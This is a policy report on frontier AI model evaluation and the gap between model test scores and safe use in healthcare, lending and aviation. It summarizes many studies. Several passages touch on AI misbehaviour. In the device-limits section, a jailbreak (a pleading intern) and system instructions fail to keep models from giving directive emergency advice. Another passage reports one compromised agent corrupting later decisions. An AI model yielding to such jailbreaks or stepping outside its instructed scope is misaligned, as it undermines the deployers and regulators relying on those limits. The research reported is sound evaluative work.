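CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and said it had renegotiated earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 gave the leading role to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a group of agencies led by the NSA had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted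 partners.

The order is about outside threats, including threats to particular sectors. It directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security services, including covered models that could find weaknesses in their systems. As Ropes & Gray describes it, the order's review process does not measure whether those models would make mistakes in a hospital's or bank's own work.

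The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. People briefed on it told Axios that it covered only closed models, whose weights the public can't download, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Several officials would share the review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30 days, companies would keep the models in high-security environments, limit their own employees' access and log who used the models. The government encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing near-final models makes the results more relevant to what people will use, but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

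#### What has happened since August

Little about the process has become public. On the day of an industry meeting at the White House, Forlini (2026) reported that only selected companies knew the framework's details. Three weeks later, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

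CAISI has become less open over the same period. By November it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help criminals do the same. But the government could list the participants, or say how many reviews it had finished, without revealing how any attack worked. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the process has delayed a model or led a developer to fix one. A bank supervisor or medical regulator outside the process can't build on its results either.

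#### Whether the process is voluntary

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Critics argue that later events have made this limit obsolete. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for one customer at a time. OpenAI complied and began with a small group of partners. It received the government's go-ahead for a broad launch in July.

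Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. In his article for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concludes that the system is voluntary in name only. He accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the absence of public rules, court review and limits set by Congress.

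The two events Conner relies on show why a developer might hesitate to refuse a government request, though both happened before the government finished the framework and so don't show how it has worked. The order gave the government no power to stop a release, but the Commerce Department already had power over exports and used it. A developer that gets a request from the NSA can't easily ignore the possibility that another agency will act if it refuses. Ropes & Gray expected another kind of pressure, noting that voluntary schemes tend to become the standard for judging a company once its competitors have joined.

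### Where evaluation duties have force

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found a similar reliance on older powers outside the United States. They divided 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills into provisions, 136 of which concerned evaluation or verification. Only six of these were in binding law. Ninety involved self-assessment, and 30 allowed for an independent third party. Most named a type of test but did not specify what a model had to do to pass.

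The study's summary lists only the EU as placing a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings also include a South Korean law whose duties apply to companies that build models. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body of some kind, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

Evaluation duties have more force when the body imposing them already has power over an organization for other reasons. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance that calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not a statute, but a bank that ignores it risks its license. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its own agencies to assess the AI systems they use. Japan's government includes test requirements in its purchasing rules, so suppliers must meet them to win contracts.

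Financial regulators stand out in the study's count of enforceable soft law, meaning guidance with some power behind it. Just four documents on financial services contain 15 of the 55 provisions classed this way. The count covers all four of the study's subjects, which include risk assessment and incident reporting as well as evaluation.

#### How strong the evidence is

The researchers worked from original texts collected between June 8 and July 30, 2026. They recorded a duty as missing only after completing a predefined search, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. The overall pattern held when the researchers reran the main analysis without 12 documents that covered AI only by defining generative AI or a similar subclass.

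The finding about existing power is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because it follows partly from the coding rules. The researchers classed a recommendation as enforceable if the body that issued it had enforcement powers. Guidance from financial regulators was therefore bound to score higher than guidance from an AI institute without such powers, whether or not any bank obeyed it.

Better evidence comes from the experts the researchers consulted, though it covers only a few countries. One in Japan said companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, despite initial resistance from industry. The researchers did not observe whether companies elsewhere ran the tests the documents describe, or whether regulators acted on the results.

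The researchers chose their sample of jurisdictions deliberately and say that the findings should not be generalized. They left out the United States and China, where developers build most frontier models, and excluded defense and national security, where governments may do some of their most demanding tests. For documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, they relied partly on AI translation. The paper is a working draft, and the researchers present their broader account of borrowed institutions as a hypothesis.

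The study also found that, of the 97 provisions in documents written for a single sector, only four concerned evaluating a general model itself, and none of the four was enforceable. All the enforceable provisions applied to systems already running inside a supervised organization. A central bank can press a bank to drop a model that fails its review, but the developer can keep selling the same model to hospitals and airlines.

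## Do a model's test results predict how safely it works in a sector?

Language models do well on medical licensing exams, so a hospital might expect a product built on one to give sound advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested a version of that expectation in a randomized study from the University of Oxford. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) compares what three models could work out alone with what members of the public worked out by talking to them.

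### The Oxford study

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave each up to two scenarios, and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

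When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, and chose the right response about as often as the people using the models.

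Much of the information never reached the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 people added symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of all conversations, 26 percentage points below their score when tested alone.

The loss at the next step was even larger. People gave a relevant condition in only about half as many cases as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them relevant, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

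The researchers then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing exam questions about the same conditions where people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, also did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well people did in it. Either test would have given a developer little warning of which scenarios would go wrong.

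The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to read the answer carefully. The study also provides little evidence about the emergency triage tool, because that tool's users are mostly nurses. But it shows how much a score can overstate a product's value when the test supplies information that users would have to supply themselves.

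### Newer models and the format of the test

All three models are now out of date. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026), a study of how models respond to patients' mistaken beliefs, lists Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the free models in the two most widely used chat assistants. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but did not know whether their users would also do better. The old models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so more medical knowledge could have raised that score by only about five percentage points. A newer model would help people more by asking for missing symptoms and giving advice that is harder to misunderstand.

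People use these systems to decide whether they need care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. It also summarizes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) adds that in borderline cases the advice shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms.

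These results came from written cases without human users, and the test format may have made the product look worse than it was. The researchers required it to choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) compared this exam format with messages like those a patient might type. Across five models and 17 scenarios, average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

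The effect was much larger in one asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 gave the right urgency in four of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The researchers wrote the patient messages themselves, used language models to grade the answers, and couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. Their results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, but they show that test scores can understate a model's safety as well as overstate it.

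An emergency department's triage tool may well require the model to choose one of four or five urgency categories, whereas a person chatting about asthma never has to ask for a multiple-choice answer. The exam format might therefore be the more realistic test for the triage tool. Nobody can tell which score is relevant without knowing how a product prompts the model and how the answers are used.

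A more recent study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that GPT-5.5 and two other models accurately answered many patient questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors, especially in urgent cases. The study tested the models alone, so it can't show whether patients would notice those errors or add to them.

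### What happens when clinicians use a model

Several studies of trained users have had much better results. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared clinicians using a customized AI system with clinicians using traditional resources. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomly chosen half of the students had access to a language model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answers with sources and could change their own.

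| Study | Users | What the researchers measured | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 70 clinicians | Diagnostic accuracy | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if it gave a second opinion |
| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* | 68 medical students | Correct leading diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Correct answers to dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% |
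| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 members of the public | At least one relevant condition named | 47% | Less than 34.5% |

The tasks differ too much to compare the percentages directly. Clinicians and medical students probably did better partly because they know which details matter and can recognize a plausible diagnosis. In one rheumatology case, involving a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model found the diagnosis, while none of the students without one did.

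#### Trust in wrong answers

The dermatology study shows how an average improvement can hide harm. After seeing the model's advice, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain of 87 correct answers in 736 decisions is the 11.8-percentage-point rise in the table.

Most of the harm came from citations that looked convincing. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians abandoned their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the model's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. Sources also helped physicians accept correct advice.

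The physicians didn't get the full benefit of the tool either. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that the tool was right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions for which they report its accuracy by citation support. That is higher than the physicians' final accuracy of 82.6% on the wider set of questions. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), likewise found that clinicians working with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

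According to the medical reference service epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians using AI in five kinds of cognitive work. If they are right, taking the clinician out of those tasks would make the model's test score a better guide to the results. The first loss in the Oxford study would remain, though, because somebody would still have to tell the model what was wrong.

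#### From better notes to healthier patients

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested a model in routine care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the record while a clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and several of the study's authors work for OpenAI or Penda. The reviewers could also judge only what clinicians had written down, and the tool encourages fuller notes.

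A randomized trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether the tool affected patients. It assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and analyzed 9,347 patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not have the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

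The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit but makes a large one unlikely. It found no safety problem, though it was too small to detect rare harms. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in hospitalizations or deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel judged that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Testing a model alone would not reveal that some physicians in the dermatology study trusted it too much, or that many of Penda's clinicians apparently trusted it too little.

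Google has also tested a chatbot at one hospital, where it took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for one of the preset safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. By the 3/n rule, 98 conversations without a safety stop are still compatible with a true stop rate of about one in 33.

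### Instructions, tools and updates

A lot also depends on what a deployer adds to a model, as Penda found. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, but it was hard to choose when it should give advice. If advice arrived when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and was reluctant to take it back. Penda eventually had the tool check each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved on to the next.

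Penda also rewrote the model's instructions and examples to make the tool more lenient about patient histories, because early versions gave red alerts for so many missing details that clinicians might have stopped reading them. It chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. A model that reasoned for longer might have scored higher on tests but been worse for these clinics because its advice could have come too late.

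OpenAI wrote of the Penda study that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor". OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the difficulties that Korom and colleagues describe mostly support it, at least for this tool. Better timing and active encouragement from managers increased the tool's effect without any change in the model's medical knowledge.

A model update can undo such adjustments. Penda designed AI Consult to make the model easy to replace, but it had tuned the alerts by testing them with clinicians. A new model with a better medical score might follow the same instructions more literally and issue twice as many red alerts. Clinicians might then ignore more of them, including important ones.

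Developers also update models faster than researchers publish studies of them. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, almost 16 months later. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. Testing with people can still be quick. The Oxford team gathered its 2,400 answers in eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total. A developer could repeat such a study for each major update, although a trial that follows patients would take longer and cost far more.

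### Finance and aviation

There is much less evidence from finance. No published trial appears to have given loan officers a current model and compared their decisions with the model's score on financial questions. Researchers have instead kept the model the same and changed the information or instructions around it.

In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo answered 150 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about US companies' financial filings. It got 85% right when it was given the passages that contained the answers, but 19% when it had to find them with a search tool that covered all the filings. Models and search tools have improved greatly since then. But a bank's lending assistant still has to find the right page in an application before it can summarize that page, and a test that supplies the page does not measure that step.

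*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated work in healthcare and finance. It compared three levels of capability and two versions of the agents' context, which includes their instructions, reference documents and tool descriptions. More capable agents behaved better, but the context also strongly affected reliability. The paper concludes that capability alone does not show whether an agent is ready for use.

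Bousetouane instead proposes scoring an agent separately on behavior, context, compliance and governance, then combining the scores with a geometric mean so that one very low score counts heavily. An agent with three scores of 90 and one of 10 would have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of about 52. Some failures, such as prohibited use, block release regardless of the combined score. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software he used, and his tests didn't involve loan officers or borrowers. The tests are reasonable evidence that a bank's instructions matter, but they can't show how many bad loans would follow.

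A bank could plant serious mistakes in 50 of 500 loan summaries, give the summaries to loan officers along with the full applications, and count how many mistakes the officers caught. If they caught 45, the assistant's errors would do much less harm than if they caught five, even though its accuracy would be the same.

Aviation appears to have no comparable study. Developers can measure how often a model finds the right page of a maintenance manual, but there are no published results on how often mechanics notice when it finds the wrong one. A repair shop therefore can't tell how many of the model's errors its mechanics and inspectors would catch.

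### Why testing the product is not enough

If a model's score is a poor predictor of how safely it works in a sector, a regulator might ignore the score and test only finished products. That would work reasonably well for many errors that arise in use. The FDA's proposed competency assessment takes this approach.

Testing only the products built on a model would not work for outside threats. A firm that sells a medical triage product has no reason to test its model's hacking ability, and a criminal would use the model through another service. Every medical, banking and aviation product built on the model could pass its tests while the model could still be used to attack all three sectors.

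For these threats, a test of the model is a more direct measure of the danger because attackers can use the model without going through a hospital or bank. But attackers can misunderstand advice or leave out information, just as patients do. In the randomized trial of laboratory tasks, novices with access to language models did no better than those with only the internet. An untrained person may therefore be able to do less with a model than its knowledge of biology or hacking suggests, although an expert or an autonomous agent might use far more of that knowledge.

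Product tests can also miss a weakness that many products share. Suppose a model misreads one kind of table in one of every 2,000 documents, and 20 companies each test their own product built on it on 500 documents. Each company has only a 22% chance of seeing the error, and might dismiss a single error as a fluke. Across all 10,000 documents there would be about five such errors, enough for someone with all the results to notice a pattern, but no single company or regulator would have them all.

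The asthma experiment shows how comparing models can help. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models did badly when they had to choose a letter, while the Claude models did not. A triage firm that had tested only its own product might have concluded that its model knew too little about asthma. By comparing models and answer formats, Fraile Navarro and colleagues traced most of the failures to the way they asked for the answer. Other products that force a model to choose a category might have the same problem, though the researchers established the effect in detail for only one medical case.

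Using one AI product to check another can also fail as a safeguard if both use the same model. Suppose a bank buys a second product to check its lending assistant's summaries, and each product misses a debt in one of every 100 applications. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same debt in one of every 10,000. But if both products use the same model and misread the same badly scanned statements, they could both miss it in as many as one of every 100. Separate tests would show each product to be 99% accurate in either case. The bank would have to test them together, or know which model each one used, to discover that the second product added almost nothing.

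## Which sector risks does no one evaluate?

Someone with chest pain can ask a general chatbot what to do instead of using the hospital's triage tool. Medical regulators generally don't check such chatbots, and general AI evaluators mostly look for other dangers. A risk can go untested because no organization has the legal power to test for it, because no one has a good method, or because an organization with the power and the method lacks staff and money. New legal powers would help only with the first problem.

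### General chatbots and intended use

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload medical records and ask about test results or upcoming appointments. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect medical records, wellness apps* (2026).

In its announcement, OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". US device law depends on intended use, so if the FDA accepts that description, ChatGPT Health isn't a medical device and OpenAI doesn't have to show the agency that it is safe. The same software would be a device if OpenAI sold it to diagnose chest pain. The legal exclusion for software that supports clinicians wouldn't help OpenAI, because the FDA has indicated that decision support for patients counts as a device.

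Two student writers argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that a maker's statement isn't enough to settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA can also consider the product's design, its distribution, and what the maker knows about its actual use. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms, and the writers consider failing to block such questions a design choice. The argument is plausible, but it would matter only if the FDA adopted it, and the agency has recently been moving the other way.

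On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the agency did so without public input and narrowed the range of products it would oversee. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said companies could offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, according to MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables, decision support tools*. But the agency kept its oversight of software that replaces clinical judgment or influences time-critical care (Orrick, *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables*, 2026), which could well include advice about chest pain.

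The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 doesn't settle whether a chatbot counts as a device, because it applies only to functions that already meet that definition. The FDA's idea of judging advice by its substance, whatever the disclaimer, would help it rank the risk of devices but wouldn't necessarily bring a chatbot under device law.

#### Can instructions keep a model within its purpose?

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether a model would stay within the limits for unregulated tools when instructed to. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a doctor's office support tool that the FDA had not authorized as a device. The tool could give health professionals information, but it could not direct their judgment or give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

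The researchers wrote scenarios for five areas of medicine. In each, they asked about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest, a stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran every scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers about emergencies.

Both models' final answers on preventive care kept to the rules, although Llama-3 began to give specific advice four times before replacing it with an apology. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 answers and Llama-3 did so in 13. The researchers then added 48 examples of device and non-device support from FDA guidance, but the overall rates in emergencies stayed the same.

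They also tried a jailbreak, a plea from an intern who didn't know what to do. The jailbreak was mostly unnecessary, and GPT-4 gave device-like advice less often after it, in 80% of answers with the basic instructions and 68% with the examples.

The study was small, and both models are long out of date. A current model might follow the instructions more closely. The FDA has also replaced the guidance the study used. But it still oversees software that influences time-critical care, so much of the emergency advice could still count as device-like.

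However, obeying the instructions might not have been safer. Telling a bystander to call an ambulance and prepare for CPR is directive, but it is good advice in a cardiac arrest. Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems generous, because Llama-3 suggested aspirin for a suspected stroke, which could worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. The FDA's criteria for what counts as a device don't separate good advice from bad. An agency would have to test the answers to do that, and a product outside device law doesn't have to undergo such a test.

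#### Europe, Britain and advice about money

EU and UK device law also relies heavily on the purpose a manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising. The review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general models come with warnings against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them that way. According to the review, existing models would probably not meet the rules for devices.

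The National Commission wants Britain to update its definition of a medical device, and in earlier research for the commission, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, according to HTN. The MHRA recently clarified that software is not a device if it is meant only to transcribe or summarize consultations for a clinician to review. Unless the government changes the definition, a consumer chatbot's status will still depend mainly on what its developer states.

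Financial advice has a similar gap. Bank examiners can ask a bank about its lending assistant, but not about the general chatbot that an applicant consulted before deciding how much to borrow. Laws on investment advice mostly apply to companies in the business of giving it, and a chatbot's developer can say that its product isn't meant for that. If the chatbot's error in a mortgage calculation leads someone to apply for too large a loan, the bank will see only an ordinary application.

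This gap is mainly legal, but evaluation methods are also a problem. In Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman suggests that regulators could authorize "generalized" decision support without tying it to one medical use, but he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to ensure that such a broad product is safe and effective.

### Suppliers beyond a regulator's reach

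US credit unions are financial cooperatives that take deposits and make loans much as banks do. But their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, can't examine the technology companies that serve them, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The three federal bank regulators can examine certain bank suppliers and make them correct problems, as America's Credit Unions' *Government Accountability Office Report on AI and Financial Services* explains.

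Suppose 200 credit unions buy the same lending assistant from one software company. An NCUA examiner can ask each one how it checked the product, but can't visit the company that built it. A credit union with a dozen employees may have little to show the examiner except the company's sales material.

GAO first asked Congress to consider giving the NCUA this power in 2015. Congress still hadn't granted it by September 2026, when Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*, reported on a new attempt. The bill, H.R. 10230, would also give the power to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which lacks it too. The NCUA once held the power temporarily, until it lapsed. An earlier version of the bill passed a House committee two Congresses ago but never reached a full House vote.

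The Defense Credit Union Council opposes the bill, arguing that Congress should first identify the specific gap and consult the credit unions that would bear the costs. The cost objection is reasonable, but GAO has already identified the gap, and asking 200 customers about one supplier's product is also expensive.

The bill wouldn't be enough by itself, because once the legal obstacle was gone, the NCUA's next obstacle would be a lack of resources. Its guidance on models dates from 2016 and covers only interest-rate risk. By March 2026 the agency had set up a web page of AI resources, but GAO didn't accept this as the detailed guidance it had recommended. The Credit Union Connection, which opposes the new power, questions whether an agency with one board member and far fewer staff can produce better guidance.

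The NCUA and the three bank regulators have also proposed joint guidance on managing outside suppliers, with comments due by December 16, according to Newsroom America. Credit unions can use such guidance to decide what to ask their suppliers, but it can't give the NCUA a power that Congress has withheld. Even a regulator that can examine the software company may have trouble reaching the model developer, which supplies that company and may have no contract with the bank or credit union.

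### Updates after validation

A developer's update can affect a product in ways that have little to do with medical or financial knowledge. The underlying model may determine what a device refuses to discuss and how it formats its answers, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). If the developer tightened its rules on self-harm, a consumer chatbot could become safer, but the triage tool might stop giving nurses ratings for patients who had taken an overdose.

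The FDA has asked how device makers could detect such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026) adds that makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

One method is to run the same cases regularly and compare the results. Suppose the triage firm has 1,000 cases, 20 of them strokes. Before an update, the tool gets 20 cases wrong, none of them strokes. Afterwards it gets 15 wrong, including five strokes. Its accuracy has risen from 98% to 98.5%, but it now misses a quarter of the strokes. The firm would notice this only if it checked strokes separately, and it might have too few cases of rarer conditions to detect a similar change in those.

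Whoever evaluates a product also has to know when the model inside it has been updated. The FDA's quality rules apply to makers of finished devices and not to companies that supply components, so a device maker normally depends on its contract with the supplier for notice of an update. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical information up to date for companies building on them, but that requirement doesn't ensure that anyone retests the finished product.

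For the triage firm, the gap is mainly legal, because a usable method exists but the developer may have no duty to announce the change. A small aircraft repair shop probably has no test cases and nobody to run them, so it would also lack the resources to act on a notice.

### Failures that many firms share

The 2008 financial crisis showed that models at many banks can fail together. Banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme market stress, according to American Banker. Regulators issued guidance on model risk in 2011, partly in response. But the guidance that replaced it excludes generative AI, and so does EASA's first AI proposal for aviation.

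Suppose each of 50 lenders has a 2% chance in any year that its assistant will start overstating applicants' incomes. If the lenders use unrelated models, about one a year will have the problem, and the chance of ten or more having it in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all use one model and the fault is in that model, most years will be trouble-free, but about once in 50 years all 50 will make bad loans at once. Each lender's own risk is 2% either way, so its validation report could look the same.

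Borrowers face a shared risk too. When one bank wrongly refuses a self-employed applicant, she can usually try another, but that won't help if every bank's assistant misreads her income in the same way.

AI agents could spread an error further by passing it to one another. Galileo AI, which sells AI monitoring tools, found that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, according to American Banker. The figure may not apply to an actual bank, but testing each agent separately could miss this kind of failure.

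This gap exists mainly because test results are hard to combine. A supervisor can ask its own banks which models they use, but one bank may test summaries while another tests recommendations. There is also a legal obstacle when the same model serves hospitals and airlines too, because no single regulator can demand results from all three sectors.

### Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Weissman expects state governments and hospitals to have a growing opportunity to fill gaps in federal oversight. In Utah, the Department of Commerce, which oversees professional licensing, has stepped in. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements that temporarily relax state rules for a company while the state watches how the company's product performs. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the office's director, Zach Boyd,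 calls redrawing the legal lines between professional roles the department's "core expertise".

Utah's first prescribing pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10%. The state's medical board urged Utah to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill at that stage.

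Utah has since gone further with a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The pilot began on October 5, 2026. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

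The pilot tests whether physicians agree with the system's prescriptions for actual patients. If they objected to none of the first 100, the state could be 95% confident that they would object to fewer than 3% of such prescriptions. After 500 without an objection, the limit would be 0.6%. The weekly checks are less sensitive. If reviewers checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were unsafe, they would find an unsafe one about every five weeks.

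A reviewer can miss an error if the record is wrong. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, for example, and a physician who reads the same form as the AI won't learn of a pregnancy that the patient left out. Reviewing prescriptions also doesn't reveal which patients the system wrongly turned away, or whether anyone's skin improved. The stages of review depend on the number of patients, so a new version of the model introduced after the 500th patient could be checked only through the weekly sample, unless the state restarted the count. Good results with acne creams would also be weak evidence of how well AI would prescribe for heart disease.

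Utah can relax its own licensing rules but not federal device law. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and see potential for confusion among regulators.

### Who tests for which risk

The three products are invented, so the table describes what bodies of each type usually do. "Tests" means the body runs tests itself. "Could" means it has the skill to test, or the power to demand tests, but doesn't routinely run them.

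| Product | Risk | Model developer | Product maker or deployer | Domain regulator | General AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | It misses a heart attack | Does not | Tests | Could; reviews the maker's tests | Could, with clinicians |
| Triage tool | A patient asks a general chatbot instead | Tests, by choice | Does not | Could, if the chatbot counts as a device | Could, with clinicians |
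| Triage tool | A model update changes its ratings | Could | Could, by rerunning its cases | Could, by requiring reruns | Could, with the maker's cases |
| Lending assistant | It misreads an irregular income | Does not | Tests | Could; examines the bank's tests | Could, with loan files |
| Lending assistant | One supplier's fault affects many credit unions | Does not | Could, but sees only its own results | Does not; the NCUA can't examine the supplier | Could, with the supplier's consent |
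| Lending assistant | Many lenders wrongly refuse the same applicants | Could | Does not | Could, by comparing lenders | Could, with results from many lenders |
| Maintenance assistant | It gives the wrong value for a bolt | Does not | Could; mechanics may check single values | Could; inspects the shop's work | Could, with the manuals |
| Maintenance assistant | A model update changes how it reads manuals | Could | Could, if it has test cases | Does not | Could, with the manuals |
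| All three | Criminals use the model to attack the sector | Tests | Does not | Does not | Tests |

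## Can one evaluation of a shared model serve many regulators?

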